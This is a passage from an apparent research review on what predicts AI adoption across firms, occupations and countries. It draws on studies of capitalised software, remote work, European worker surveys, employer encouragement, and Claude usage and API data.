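Use also accelerated in early 2026 at the same time for companies that had adopted in different quarters. Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected all customers at once, beyond the normal growth in use after adoption. Better models or a better product could be the cause. Either would matter for forecasts, because a firm's preparation can't explain a change that happens at all firms simultaneously.

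To see which companies adopted, they matched accounts to the financial reports of listed American companies. Adopters had a median of 2,934 employees, against 424 for the others, and about eleven times the median revenue. They then tested whether three kinds of earlier investment predicted adoption in 2024 and 2025, allowing for size, industry, and revenue and assets per employee:

| Investment per employee by 2021 | Coefficient, all companies | Coefficient without technology and high-research industries | 95% interval for the latter |
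|---|---|---|---|
| Selling, general and administrative spending | 0.020 | 0.010 | −0.004 to 0.024 |
| Research and development | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.005 |
| Capitalised software | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.006 to 0.018 |

Capitalised software is software that a company records as an asset in its accounts. Chatterji and colleagues measured it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. This avoids a serious problem with the OECD surveys, which don't show whether firms had already digitalised or did so to prepare for AI.

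The coefficient of 0.008 means that a company with ten times as much software per employee was about 1.8 percentage points more likely to adopt in a given year. In the same regression, a company with ten times as many employees was about 3.9 points more likely to adopt, roughly twice the difference for software. The true effects are probably larger, because Chatterji and colleagues kept only a random sample of adopters to protect commercial information. This lowers the share of adopters in the data, which shrinks every coefficient.

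When technology and high-research industries are excluded, the software estimate barely falls, but its standard error doubles from 0.003 to 0.006 because the number of observations drops from 1,076 to 477. The confidence interval includes both zero and the original estimate of 0.008. The data therefore can't show whether software predicts adoption in ordinary companies such as retailers and insurers, where the question is most interesting.

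Capitalised software is also a poor measure of a firm's digital records. Companies usually count subscriptions to cloud software as a running expense, so a firm that keeps all its records in rented systems may have almost no capitalised software. Another firm could own expensive software without keeping good records in it.

The strongest predictor of adoption was selling, general and administrative spending, which covers advertising and the salaries of sales and office staff. Economists often use it to approximate a firm's organisational know-how, but it will also be high in firms where many employees work at desks. Language models can help with more of the work in desk jobs than in other jobs, so the coefficient may partly reflect exposure to AI. Companies with more buildings and machinery per employee were generally less likely to adopt, which is consistent with this explanation.

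The account data cover only one product, so a company whose staff use ChatGPT on personal accounts, or that buys AI from Microsoft or Anthropic, counts as a non-adopter unless OpenAI's records show it is a customer on another plan. This could bias the estimate in either direction. Chatterji and colleagues point out that if software-rich firms also buy more from OpenAI's rivals, the gap between adopters and others will look too small. But if firms with little software use AI mostly through personal accounts, they would look further behind than they are.

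Three of the five authors work for OpenAI and the other two were its paid contractors. OpenAI benefits from evidence that large, successful companies buy its product, and outsiders can't easily check the account data. But the weak software result doesn't obviously benefit OpenAI, and the paper openly reports that the estimate is imprecise.

### Remote work as a rung on the ladder

Firms that buy a lot of software may already be inclined to try AI early, in which case the software itself has no effect on adoption. Schubert (2026) uses remote work to address this problem in *Organizational Technology Ladders*. Remote work should increase digital record-keeping, because colleagues who don't share an office have to put more into messages, shared files and recorded meetings. Schubert's own explanation, however, emphasises investment in data systems, cloud services and technical skills.

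Schubert used American online job advertisements to test whether firms that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 mentioned generative AI more often in 2023 and 2024. Technically minded firms might do both, so a simple comparison would mislead. Schubert therefore used a pressure to offer remote work that was unrelated to AI. Firms that recruit in places where their competitors offer remote jobs have to offer them too, or lose applicants. Schubert predicted each firm's remote hiring from this pressure and used only the predicted part. A second version used long commutes, which make staff more eager to work from home.

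For every 10-percentage-point increase in remote hiring, the share of advertisements mentioning generative AI rose by 0.4 points. Among occupations within the same firm, the difference was 0.7 points. For a firm that places 2,000 advertisements a year, 200 more remote jobs would mean about 8 more advertisements mentioning generative AI. The increase is small in absolute terms, but few firms mentioned generative AI at all in those years.

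The method works only if pressure from competitors affects AI hiring through remote work alone. Places where many employers offer remote jobs may also have many software engineers, who could lead firms there to adopt AI. Schubert controls for firms' technical hiring before the pandemic, their industry and, in some versions, their city, which reduces this problem but can't rule it out. Job advertisements also show what a firm says it wants from recruits rather than whether it uses AI, so Firm A could process all its invoices with AI without mentioning it in an advertisement.

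Schubert also found a much larger effect in firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Such an order suggests that remote work had gone badly, so Schubert proposes that these firms adopted AI to escape the problems of scattered teams. If so, remote work led to AI adoption partly by creating a need for it, and records and software explain less of the effect than the ladder image implies.

### Could something else explain the link?

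Calvino and colleagues and Chatterji and colleagues both control for firm size and still find a link between software and AI adoption. Industry is harder to rule out as an explanation, because Chatterji and colleagues compared companies within broad sectors in the software regressions. The American industry classification puts law firms and veterinary practices in the same sector, but a language model can help with far more of a lawyer's work than a vet's, and the lawyers probably have more software too.

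Firms with higher-skilled workforces tend to use both more software and more AI. Calvino and colleagues could link their surveys to individual employee records in three countries. Firms whose share of graduates was one percentage point higher were more likely to use AI, by 0.53 percentage points in Denmark, 0.24 in the Netherlands and 0.15 in Portugal. For AI, this link remained after they controlled for digital intensity. Graduates could matter because they know how to use the technology, or because of task content, since their jobs involve more reading and writing.

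There is less evidence about management. In a 2023 British survey, firms in which more than 80 per cent of managers had degrees were 4 percentage points more likely to use AI, but the result was only weakly significant, and formal management qualifications made no detectable difference. Qualifications are a poor guide to whether someone keeps good records or finishes projects, so good management could still account for some of the link with software.

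The surveys also provide much more evidence on software than on the other two conditions. Zolas and colleagues asked whether firms held information in digital form, but not whether the records were complete or included the reasons for decisions. No study described here measures process standardisation.

These measures miss differences in firms' internal records, as a case in *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) illustrates. In 2025 the consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and gave it 200,000 pages of internal documents about past projects that had moved clients from one system to another. KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant but not the archive, which took work to assemble because KPMG had to decide which of three million documents to include. A survey would have recorded only that KPMG uses AI and has business software, as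 its competitors do. Coding errors reportedly fell by half, and consultants said they saved about 90 minutes a day, but these are the firm's own results with no comparison group, so they can't show how much the archive contributed.

Castellacci reviewed 44 studies of AI in firms and argues that researchers should study individual applications rather than whole firms, because one firm may use AI in many unrelated ways. The codification thesis should also be about individual applications, since the same firm can have an excellent claims manual but no account plans.

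None of the studies described here compares the effects of codification and task exposure in the same regression. Calvino and colleagues and Chatterji and colleagues do not measure exposure. Schubert comes closest, because he controls for how suitable each firm's jobs are for generative AI, with a score based on the method of Eloundou and colleagues. He finds that, at a given level of exposure, firms that had hired for technical and managerial skills adopted AI faster. This result has the same form as the exposure × codification term in the test proposed earlier, but with skills in place of codification.

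Much of the data for a better test already exists. In Denmark and Portugal, Calvino and colleagues had data on each firm's software and the occupations of its staff. A researcher could use the occupations to calculate each firm's exposure, then check whether ERP or cloud software in 2019 predicted AI use in 2026 among firms with equally exposed workforces.

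## Why do countries with similar jobs use AI at different rates?

An accounts clerk in Denmark and one in Romania have the same exposure score, so if task content alone decided where AI arrives first, they would use it about equally often. Nobody has run a firm-level test of whether a firm's own software and records also matter. Comparing one occupation across countries is a rough substitute, which looks at national conditions instead. Lewandowski and colleagues found that people in poorer countries do more routine work than people with the same occupation in richer ones, so this comparison holds task content only roughly constant.

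### The same occupations in 35 countries

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) makes the widest comparison of this kind, using face-to-face interviews that Eurofound, an EU agency, held with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly in the first half of 2024. Interviewers asked whether people used AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave ChatGPT as an example. Twelve per cent said yes. The share ranged from under 3 per cent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

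Henseke measured exposure with an index based on the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues. Language models applied the rubric to the tasks in the OECD's survey of adult skills, which records what workers do and how often. An occupation's score is the share of its workers whose jobs fall in the most exposed fifth of all jobs. Henseke gave each occupation the same score in all 35 countries.

In the least exposed fifth of occupations, 1.5 per cent of workers used AI, compared with nearly 25 per cent in the most exposed fifth. A worker whose occupation was one standard deviation more exposed was 10.1 percentage points more likely to use AI than someone of the same age and sex in the same country. Controlling for education, seniority and computer use reduced this difference to 6.6 points, and adding workplace size, industry and employment status reduced it to 4.9. About half of the 10.1-point difference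 therefore reflects who holds the exposed jobs and where they work. The effect of exposure may be larger than 4.9 points, because working at a computer is part of what makes a job exposed, so controlling for it removes some of the effect.

The exposure-adoption gradient varied widely between countries. It was close to zero in Romania and Portugal, where even people in highly exposed occupations rarely used AI. Countries with more AI use overall had steeper gradients (correlation 0.89).

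The 2024 levels are out of date. The share of EU firms with at least ten workers that use AI rose from 14 per cent in early 2024 to 20 per cent in early 2025, according to *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own online surveys found that 32 per cent of workers in six European countries used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, ranging from 26 per cent in Italy to 36 per cent in Britain, compared with 43 per cent in the United States. None of the six countries is in Eastern Europe, so the rise from Henseke's 12 per cent is partly due to the different countries surveyed. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share grew by 3.6 points in the United States and by at most 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy.

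### Computer use steepens the gradient, but repetition does not

Henseke compared each country's gradient with other facts about its workforce. The strongest predictor was the share of workers who use a computer all or almost all of the time. Its correlation with the gradient was 0.88, so it accounts for roughly three-quarters of the variation between countries. With computer use held fixed, GDP per worker had almost no correlation with the gradient (0.04). Historically, countries adopted a technology sooner if they had already adopted its predecessor, and the computer is the obvious predecessor of the chatbot.

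With only 35 countries, the 0.04 estimate is imprecise. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from −0.3 to 0.4, so national income could still matter somewhat. The share of workers who had recently received training (0.49) and how much abstract work the country's jobs involve (0.41) did predict a steeper gradient at a given level of computer use.

Henseke also tested what makes AI use rise more steeply with exposure among employees in the same occupation. The table shows how many extra points of AI use per standard deviation of exposure are associated with each characteristic, first on its own and then together with the others. Education and training are yes-or-no measures, while the figures for the other characteristics are for a one-standard-deviation increase.

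| Characteristic of the worker or job | On its own | With the others | 95% interval for the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract tasks | +3.1 | +1.9 | 0.9 to 2.9 |
| Routine tasks | −0.7 | −0.5 | −1.3 to 0.3 |
| Control over the order, method and speed of work | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.4 to 1.2 |
| Say in the organisation's decisions | +2.5 | +1.6 | 0.6 to 2.6 |
| Higher education | +3.8 | +2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
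| Training in the past year | +4.0 | +2.7 | 0.0 to 5.4 |

Abstract tasks include solving problems, learning new things and making difficult decisions. Routine tasks are monotonous and repetitive. The routine row is slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero, but it should be clearly positive if standard procedures helped people use AI.

Repetition is a poor measure of process standardisation, though, as Maria's weekly round of invoices showed. Control over one's work is a better measure, because an explicit procedure fixes the order and method of the steps. If procedures steepened the gradient, it would be steeper for workers with less control. When control is the only characteristic included, the gradient is flatter for those workers. With the other characteristics included, the upper end of the interval is a 0.4-point increase in the gradient for a one-standard-deviation loss of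 control.

Henseke's results therefore support a role for software adoption, in the limited sense that people already do the work on computers, but not for process standardisation. They don't show whether digital record-keeping matters, since someone can work at a computer all day without recording the reasons for their decisions. Computer use may also partly measure the content of people's tasks, as it would if clerks in one country spent half the day with paper files and visitors while clerks in another spent it in a spreadsheet.

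Henseke correctly points out that the gradient would not steepen if AI use rose by the same number of percentage points in every occupation. It would steepen if use rose by the same proportion in every occupation. Suppose that 2 per cent of cleaners and 20 per cent of software developers use AI in one country, and 1 and 10 per cent in another. Developers are ten times as likely as cleaners to use AI in both countries, but the gap is 18 points in the first and 9 in the second, so the gradient is twice as steep in the first. Computers may steepen the gradient in this way, by multiplying AI use in every occupation by a similar factor.

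Firm data fit this pattern. Bick and colleagues found that the standard deviation of national adoption rates in Europe doubled from 4.9 percentage points in 2021 to 10.0 in 2025. The EU average rose from 8 to 20 per cent over the same years, so the gaps between countries grew in percentage points but, if anything, shrank slightly relative to the average. If computers do raise AI use proportionally, they help predict which country adopts AI first but are little help in predicting which occupation does.

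### Exposed jobs without computers

Evidence from poorer countries shows more directly how a lack of computers can hold AI back. In *Buffer or Bottleneck*, Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta (2024) estimated how many jobs in Latin America are exposed to generative AI, then adjusted for whether those workers were likely to have access to digital technology. Between 26 and 38 per cent of jobs were exposed, according to the ILO's *Generative AI could transform millions of jobs in Latin America*. A lack of digital technology held back some 17 million jobs, nearly half of those in which AI could make workers more productive, and the problem was worse in poorer countries.

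These figures come from combining exposure scores with data on access, so they assume that workers without digital tools can't benefit from AI. Nobody observed whether similar workers who had the tools used AI. The assumption is surely right for much office work, although some people can use a chatbot on a phone. It covers only the most basic form of software adoption, having a device and a connection, and a firm could have both and still keep records no better than Firm B's.

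### What a survey of users can't see

Henseke's survey measures whether workers use AI, not whether they hand work over to it. Suppose Firm A's AI system pays matching invoices overnight. The clerk who deals with the exceptions might never open it and could truthfully answer that she doesn't use AI. The survey covers only people in work, so it would also miss a clerk who lost her job to the system. Henseke acknowledges that the question misses AI that runs in the background. Firms are most likely to run AI that way for standardised work, so the survey could miss automation in the jobs where the codification thesis expects it. The flat result for routine tasks is therefore good evidence about who tries a chatbot but much weaker evidence about whose tasks firms automate.

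The survey asked workers whether technology had removed some of their tasks. AI users were 13 percentage points more likely to say yes than similar non-users, but people whose jobs were already changing may have been quicker to try AI. To get around this, Henseke divided computer users into 344 groups by occupation and country. He predicted each group's AI use from the occupation's exposure to AI and from AI use in the rest of the country, then tested whether groups with higher predicted use reported more lost tasks.

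The estimate implies that when AI use in a group is 10 points higher, the share of workers reporting lost tasks is between 5 points lower and 0.1 points higher. If the method is sound, that would rule out large losses by early 2024. The method could fail if highly exposed occupations in countries with a lot of AI use were changing for some other reason, such as remote work. Models at the time could also do much less without supervision than they can now.

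### Can a language model judge local conditions?

Henseke's index assumes that an occupation is equally exposed everywhere, an assumption that Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) dropped in *Global Automation Atlas*. They had one of Google's language models judge 18,797 O\*NET tasks separately for each of 124 economies, which produced about 2.3 million labels. A task counted as exposed if existing technology could take over a substantial part of it at good enough quality and a workable cost in that country. The technology could be AI, ordinary software or machinery, so this definition of exposure is broader than the one behind Eloundou and colleagues' scores.

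A task-country pair is one task in one country, such as processing supplier payments in Ethiopia. In low-income economies, 43.2 per cent of these pairs counted as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7 per cent in high-income economies. The share of all tasks that counted as exposed ranged from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China. Local conditions also changed how occupations ranked by exposure. The ranking in a typical high-income country correlated at 0.95 with the American one, compared with 0.76 in a typical low-income country. Unlike a proportional change in exposure, this reordering would affect which jobs AI reaches first.

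Garg and colleagues tested the labels against data on real firms. They fitted a statistical model on all countries but one, predicted the missing country, and repeated this for each country in turn:

| | World Bank survey of firms' technology | Eurostat survey of firms' AI use |
|---|---|---|
| What they predicted | How advanced a firm's technology is, by industry and business function | Share of firms using AI, by industry |
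| Countries | 12 | 23 |
| Typical error with the same score everywhere | 13.1 | 11.7 points |
| Typical error with country-specific scores | 11.4 | 10.8 points |
| Countries where the error fell | 11 | 19 |

The World Bank comparison is the easier test for the country-specific scores to pass. The fixed scores ignore differences between countries, so they predict the same technology for a given industry in Ghana and South Korea, and almost any measure that rises with development would probably do better. In the Eurostat comparison, the fixed scores were paired with an index of each country's readiness for AI, and the country-specific scores still improved on them modestly. However, an error of 10.8 points is large when only 14 to 20 per cent of EU firms used AI in 2024 and 2025.

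Almost all of the gain came from broad differences between countries. When Garg and colleagues removed the average for each country, industry and business function from the World Bank data, the scores explained less than 0.1 per cent of the remaining variation. In the Eurostat data, the corresponding correlation was −0.30, the opposite of the expected direction. The labels therefore help distinguish Denmark from Romania. But the codification thesis needs them to show, for example, whether accounting is unusually hard to automate in Ghana compared with other work there, and there is little evidence that they can.

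A test with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had a similar result. The same task made up a slightly larger share of Claude use in countries where its local score was higher, by 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the score. For broad categories of work, the figure was about 0.2.

Garg and colleagues also analysed the short reasons the language model gave for its labels. Reasons for calling a task exposed more often mentioned machinery, structured records and connected systems, while reasons for calling the same task unexposed in another country mentioned local knowledge and personal trust. For example, the model tended to rate supplier payments as easier to automate where firms had codified their invoices and approvals, which is the difference between Firm A and Firm B.

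The model's reasons fit the codification thesis, but they are only a source of hypotheses. The model received the task and the name of the country, with no data on how firms there keep records. It was also instructed to mention the country's conditions in its reason where possible. Garg and colleagues found the recurring themes in one set of reasons and checked them in 2,000 other pairs, which shows that the model gave such reasons consistently, but not that the reasons are true. The model's training data probably included many arguments that poor records hold back automation, so it could repeat the thesis without adding evidence for it.

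The labels are also uncertain near the threshold. A second language model, which judged the tasks without being given a country, agreed in 75 per cent of cases on whether a task was exposed. The 43.2 per cent figure might therefore change considerably with another model, but a gap between rich and poor countries would probably remain.

Garg and colleagues propose a proper test of the idea about records. Governments have moved administrative records online at different times, so researchers could check whether automation then rose most in tasks that rely on records. They could use the compulsory electronic invoicing described earlier in the same way, and neither test would need a language model's assessment of a country.

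### Do employers explain the gap?

Bick and colleagues offer a rival explanation, in which AI use depends mainly on whether employers encourage it. They surveyed workers in the United States, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. AI use among employees in the six European countries was on average 10.9 percentage points below the American level.

They first calculated how much of this gap would close if European workers had the American mix of age, sex, education, occupation, industry and firm size. It would shrink by 6.1 points, or about 55 per cent, with occupation, industry and firm size making up two-thirds of the reduction. Differences in what people do therefore explain a substantial part of the average gap and all of Sweden's, but nearly half of the average gap remained after adjusting for all six factors.

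The researchers then added whether the worker's employer encouraged AI use. The method multiplies the difference between countries in how common a factor is by how strongly that factor is associated with AI use. To take invented numbers, if employers encourage 50 per cent of American workers and 30 per cent of Europeans, and AI use is 40 points higher among encouraged workers, encouragement accounts for 0.2 × 40 = 8 points of the gap. In the data, it accounted for 80 per cent of the gap. This share can't be added to the earlier 55 per cent, because the jobs and firms in which AI is common are also those in which employers encourage it. With every factor included, the calculation accounted for more than 95 per cent of the gap in five of the six countries and 67 per cent in Britain.

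Among workers whose employer had given them neither AI tools nor training, 47 per cent used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10 per cent if not. Where employers provided tools without encouragement, 21 per cent used AI. Training made no difference after accounting for encouragement and tools, although Henseke found a steeper gradient in countries with more training of all kinds. Workers used AI more at firms that reward good performance, but only because those firms also encouraged it and supplied the tools.

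Encouragement explains less than the 80 per cent suggests, because it is hard to separate from use. An employer may start to encourage AI after noticing that staff already use it, and a worker who uses AI is more likely to remember being encouraged. Even if encouragement does raise use, that doesn't explain why American employers encourage it more. In *Discussion of Mind the Gap* (2025), the economist Raffaella Sadun asks whether European employers are responding sensibly to different regulations, labour markets and skills, or whether they lack information and face resistance to change.

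Codification could be part of the answer. An employer whose staff already use modern software and have easy access to their records has more reason to encourage AI. Earlier digitisation would then increase AI use through encouragement, so the two explanations would be compatible. But good managers might both invest in software and encourage AI, without the software itself affecting AI use. Bick and colleagues did not ask about firms' records or software, and Henseke's survey has no question about encouragement, so neither study can separate these possibilities. A survey that asked the same workers about records, software and encouragement would be a first step.

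Sadun also suggests that encouragement might matter more for AI than for earlier software because firms need staff to experiment. Firms can't tell in advance which tasks AI will do well, and its performance can differ between tasks that seem almost the same. Henseke's finding that having a say in the organisation's decisions steepens the gradient fits this explanation. It also resembles the evidence that computers brought the largest gains in firms that gave staff some freedom.

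Encouragement gets people to try AI, but it doesn't create the records Firm B would need to hand its invoices over to AI. Encouragement may therefore explain most of the differences in first use of AI while codification still matters for handing work over to it, and the surveys of workers measure only first use.

The size of the American lead depends on whom researchers ask. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives and found that 78 per cent of American firms and 65 per cent of German ones used AI, weighted by employment. Bick and colleagues report a narrower measure. In early 2025, 7 per cent of American firms and 4 per cent of EU firms used AI to produce goods or services. The American figure includes firms with fewer than ten workers, which the EU figure leaves out.

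### Claude use by country

Data from AI companies cover far more countries than the surveys do. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, analysed a million conversations with Claude from August 2025. For each country they calculated

usage index = share of all Claude use ÷ share of the working-age population.

The United States had 21.6 per cent of the use and about 6 per cent of the working-age population, which gives an index of 3.6. Israel had the highest index, at 7.0, followed by Singapore at 4.6. Germany's was 1.8, India's 0.27 and Nigeria's 0.2.

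A country with 1 per cent more GDP per working-age person had about 0.7 per cent more Claude use per person, so a country twice as rich had about 1.6 times the use. Income alone accounted for 71 per cent of the variation between countries. In an update based on data from November 2025, Anthropic reported that GDP per person still explained the differences between countries well, and that use was becoming more even across American states. If that pace continued, use per person would be equal across the states within two to five years.

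This is consistent with Henseke's findings. Richer European countries also use more AI, but GDP per worker stops predicting the gradient among countries with equal computer use, and Appel and colleagues did not hold computer use fixed. They list internet access and the share of knowledge workers among the likely reasons for the link with income, along with regulation, awareness and trust in AI. The first two are close to software adoption and task content, and the data can't separate them. The data also cover only one company's product, include personal use, and leave out the business plans.

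Appel and colleagues also found that people in low-use countries were more likely to delegate whole tasks to Claude, even after accounting for differences in the kinds of task, while people in high-use countries more often worked through tasks with it. If software and good records made it easier to hand work to AI, we would expect people in more digitised countries to delegate more.

The result is weak evidence against the thesis, because someone who delegates a task in a chat window has usually typed in the context already, so the firm's records hardly matter. Users also differ between countries. Coding made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide, and the few people who use Claude in a low-use country may be unusually skilled with it. Companies that connect Claude to their own software delegate far more than people who chat with it, but Appel and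 colleagues had country figures only for the chats.

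## Inside firms, which tasks are handed to AI first?

Worker surveys and chat records miss the AI that firms run in the background. Much of that AI reaches a language model through an API, so API traffic shows more directly which tasks businesses have handed over. Appel and colleagues had Claude classify a million API requests from August 2025, sampled from customers who account for about half of the traffic on Anthropic's own API.

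### What do businesses send to Claude?

Automation made up 77 per cent of the requests and augmentation 12 per cent, while chats split almost evenly between the two. The 77 per cent is probably too high because each record holds only one request and its reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. A person who refines a contract over ten requests may therefore look like someone delegating ten small jobs.

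The figure also depends on which products send the traffic. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) found that it was still about three-quarters in November 2025, but *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that it had fallen sharply by February 2026. Over those months Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew to a large share of the traffic. People often steer a coding agent while it works, which may explain the fall.

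Tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs made up 44 per cent of requests in August and 46 per cent in November, when fixing software errors alone accounted for one request in ten. Office and administrative tasks came second and rose from 10 to 13 per cent. Work like Firm A's barely appears in the requests. Building and maintaining invoice-processing systems made up 0.24 per cent of them in November, and even that label suggests developers writing software more than clerks paying bills. If Claude wrote an ordinary invoice program for Firm A, the firm could then automate its payments without sending Claude another request.

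Two other kinds of work at least doubled their share between November and February. One was sales outreach, which includes researching potential customers, filling in customer databases and drafting cold emails. The other was monitoring markets and proposing trades. Both rely largely on data that machines can already read, as the codification thesis predicts. But Anthropic highlighted only these two examples, so less codified work may have grown too.

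Nobody has linked the requests to the records of the firms behind them. An API customer may be a company that sells a coding assistant to thousands of other firms, and then we don't even know which firm's work Claude is doing.

### Is context the bottleneck?

Appel and colleagues suggest that firms hand over some tasks sooner because they can easily give Claude the information it needs. To reorganise part of a large program, Claude may have to read all of the code, which is usually stored together in one repository. To write a sales strategy for an important client, it would need both the customer database and what account executives, marketers and outside contacts remember. The insurer's claims triage and account planning differ in the same way.

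Their evidence comes from the length of requests and replies. For each task, they measured the average length of the input, meaning everything the customer sends, and of the output, each relative to the average task. The relationship across tasks was roughly

output length = *c* × (input length)^0.38,

where *c* is a constant. A task with 1 per cent more input has about 0.38 per cent more output. With twice the input, the output is 2^0.38, or 1.3, times as long, and it takes about six times the input to double the output.

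Appel and colleagues treat long outputs as a sign of complex work. Customers pay for every word they send and receive, so they have a reason to send only the context a task requires. If that is right, complex tasks need far more context than simple ones, and firms that can't collect it will struggle to hand those tasks to AI.

This is only indirect evidence of a shortage. The calculation covers requests that firms sent, so it misses projects they dropped because the information was in somebody's head. An exponent below one could also arise even if every firm had perfect records, because some tasks involve more reading than writing. A system that sorts emails, for example, reads a whole message and returns one word. Appel and colleagues mention in a footnote that some models perform worse on very long inputs, which would also make extra text less productive. Later requests in a coding session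 may also include the earlier conversation, which lengthens the input without adding anything from the firm's records.

Price seems to matter less. Businesses use Claude far more for computing tasks than for sales tasks, even though computing tasks cost over 50 per cent more per request. Among otherwise similar tasks, businesses used Claude only about 3 per cent less for those that cost 10 per cent more. This gives some support to leaving the price of running the model out of the payback formula.

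An Anthropic comparison published in June 2026 comes closer to isolating context because it holds the model fixed. Anthropic rated how much each session left to Claude's judgement on a scale from 1 to 5. In 26 of 31 kinds of output, users left more to Claude in Claude Code than in the chat service and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Among sessions using the same class of model, Sonnet, the gap was 0.26 points. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork and one instruction in Claude Code.

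Claude Code can read the files on a user's computer, so the user doesn't have to paste them in. If having to supply context limits what people delegate, that would produce the gap. But Cowork can read files too, and people who choose a coding tool may be more willing to delegate regardless of what it can read.

### Why does software development lead?

Exposure, the share of work that language models could speed up, can't explain why computing leads in AI use. Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) calculated from the scores of Eloundou and colleagues that language models could speed up 94 per cent of the work in computing and mathematical jobs and 90 per cent in office and administrative jobs. Computing tasks produce 3.5 times as much API traffic as office tasks, even though office jobs employ several times as many Americans. Computing's share of API traffic is high partly because using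 an API requires writing code. But computing tasks also make up about a third of ordinary chats with Claude, while computing jobs are about 4 per cent of American employment.

Software projects are also unusually well codified. The table compares one with account planning at the insurer.

| What an agent has to find out | Software project | Account planning |
|---|---|---|
| How things stand now | The repository holds all the code | The client database holds some of it, and the account manager remembers the rest |
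| How they got that way | The version history records who changed which line, when and often why | Scattered emails |
| Whether a change worked | Automated tests report within minutes | The client renews or leaves a year later |
| How the firm wants the work done | Instruction files, which many teams now write for agents | Nobody has written it down |

An agent asked to fix a bug can read the code, make a change, run the tests, read the error message and try again without human input. If the result is still wrong, a developer can undo it using the version history.

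How easily people can check AI's work may matter more than how skilled the AI is. In November 2025, Claude rated itself successful in 61 per cent of chats about software development and 78 per cent of chats about managing everyday life. People brought it harder problems in software, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, software is the most common use of Claude, even though roughly two in five attempts fail. Across all API requests, the success rate was 49 per cent. Developers can tolerate such rates if tests catch most failures within minutes.

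The rival explanation is that models are better at code. AI companies could train them on a vast amount of code from public repositories and use automated tests to check the results when training by trial and error. Developers also built the tools, and they built them for work they knew, while office clerks have no comparable influence over what AI companies build. When Anthropic (2025) studied how AI was changing work, it surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, whom it counted among the technology's earliest adopters.

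These explanations are hard to separate, because public repositories and tests made models good at code, and a firm's own repositories and tests make its code easy to hand over. The codified knowledge of the whole profession probably mattered more than any single firm's documentation. The case looks weakest for firm-specific instructions, since software engineering was among the fields that gained least from written skills in the test by Li and colleagues.

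The two explanations make different predictions within software. If a firm's own codification matters, coding agents should arrive first in projects with good tests and documentation. If model skill matters, their arrival should depend on the programming language and the type of problem. Researchers could check this on GitHub. According to Anthropic, the share of projects there with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Each project's history shows whether it had automated tests in 2021, before developers could have written them for agents. The comparison would have to hold the number of contributors fixed, because popular projects have more tests and more people to try new tools.

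### Which jobs do people configure agents for?

GitHub also holds the skill files that Lee and colleagues used for their index of delegation. Computer programmers score highest on the index, at 0.191, followed by software testers. Management analysts are third, at 0.185, ahead of software developers at 0.175, and the top twenty includes production managers and planning clerks. Management analysts have no repository of their clients' problems and no tests that return results within minutes, so their rank looks like evidence against the claim that codification determines which tasks AI is given first.

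This evidence is weak because the index scores a task by its average resemblance to all the skill files, including unrelated ones. Suppose a tenth of the files closely match a specialised programming task, with a similarity of 0.8, and the rest hardly match it, at 0.05. The task scores 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125. A vaguely worded task, such as gathering and organising information, might resemble every file slightly, at 0.15, and score higher although nobody has built an agent for it. Analysts' tasks may be of this kind.

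Programmers score high partly because the skill files came from GitHub, where the people who publish them are mostly technically skilled early adopters, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They found similar results in about 53,000 other skills from the Manus marketplace, but people who publish there are probably early adopters too. The data also don't show how often anyone uses a given file.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the redesign and training that earlier technologies needed may matter less for agents, at least early on, because the people who wrote these skill files described the work in plain language, without a purchasing department or an integration project. This partly contradicts the thesis, though it fits individuals automating their own routines better than it fits an insurer handing its claims to AI. An employee who writes a skill file is also codifying the work, which makes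 codification part of adopting AI rather than a precondition for it.

They also suggest how to find out why delegation falls off in the best-paid jobs that need advanced degrees. If these professionals can't specify their work in advance, the gap should shrink as agents need less specification. If they can but prefer not to, the gap should persist even as agents improve.

### Exposed tasks that AI rarely does

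Massenkoff and McCrory try to measure the gap between what language models could do and what they are used for. Their *observed exposure* counts a task only if a language model could speed it up and there is enough work-related use of it in Claude's usage data. Automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. A job's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. If a job has four equally long tasks that a model could speed up, and Claude does one automatically, helps people with another and is used too little for the other two to count, its observed exposure is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 37.5 per cent.

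Observed exposure for computing and mathematical jobs was 33 per cent, compared with a theoretical 94 per cent. Computer programmers had the highest score of any occupation, at 75 per cent, and data entry keyers reached 67 per cent. About 30 per cent of American workers were in occupations with a score of zero, such as cooks and motorcycle mechanics. The gap between observed and theoretical exposure is larger than the real shortfall in use, because developers who used Claude for every feasible task but always worked alongside it would score only 47 per cent. Work that people do with rival products is also not counted.

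Theoretical exposure scores are much better at ruling tasks out than at identifying which ones are handed to AI first. Some 97 per cent of Claude use fell on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as at least partly exposed, but many exposed tasks hardly appeared. For each additional 10 points of observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 0.6 points less job growth in an occupation from 2024 to 2034, whereas the theoretical score had no such relationship. This is mild evidence for the observed measure, because the projections are themselves guesses.

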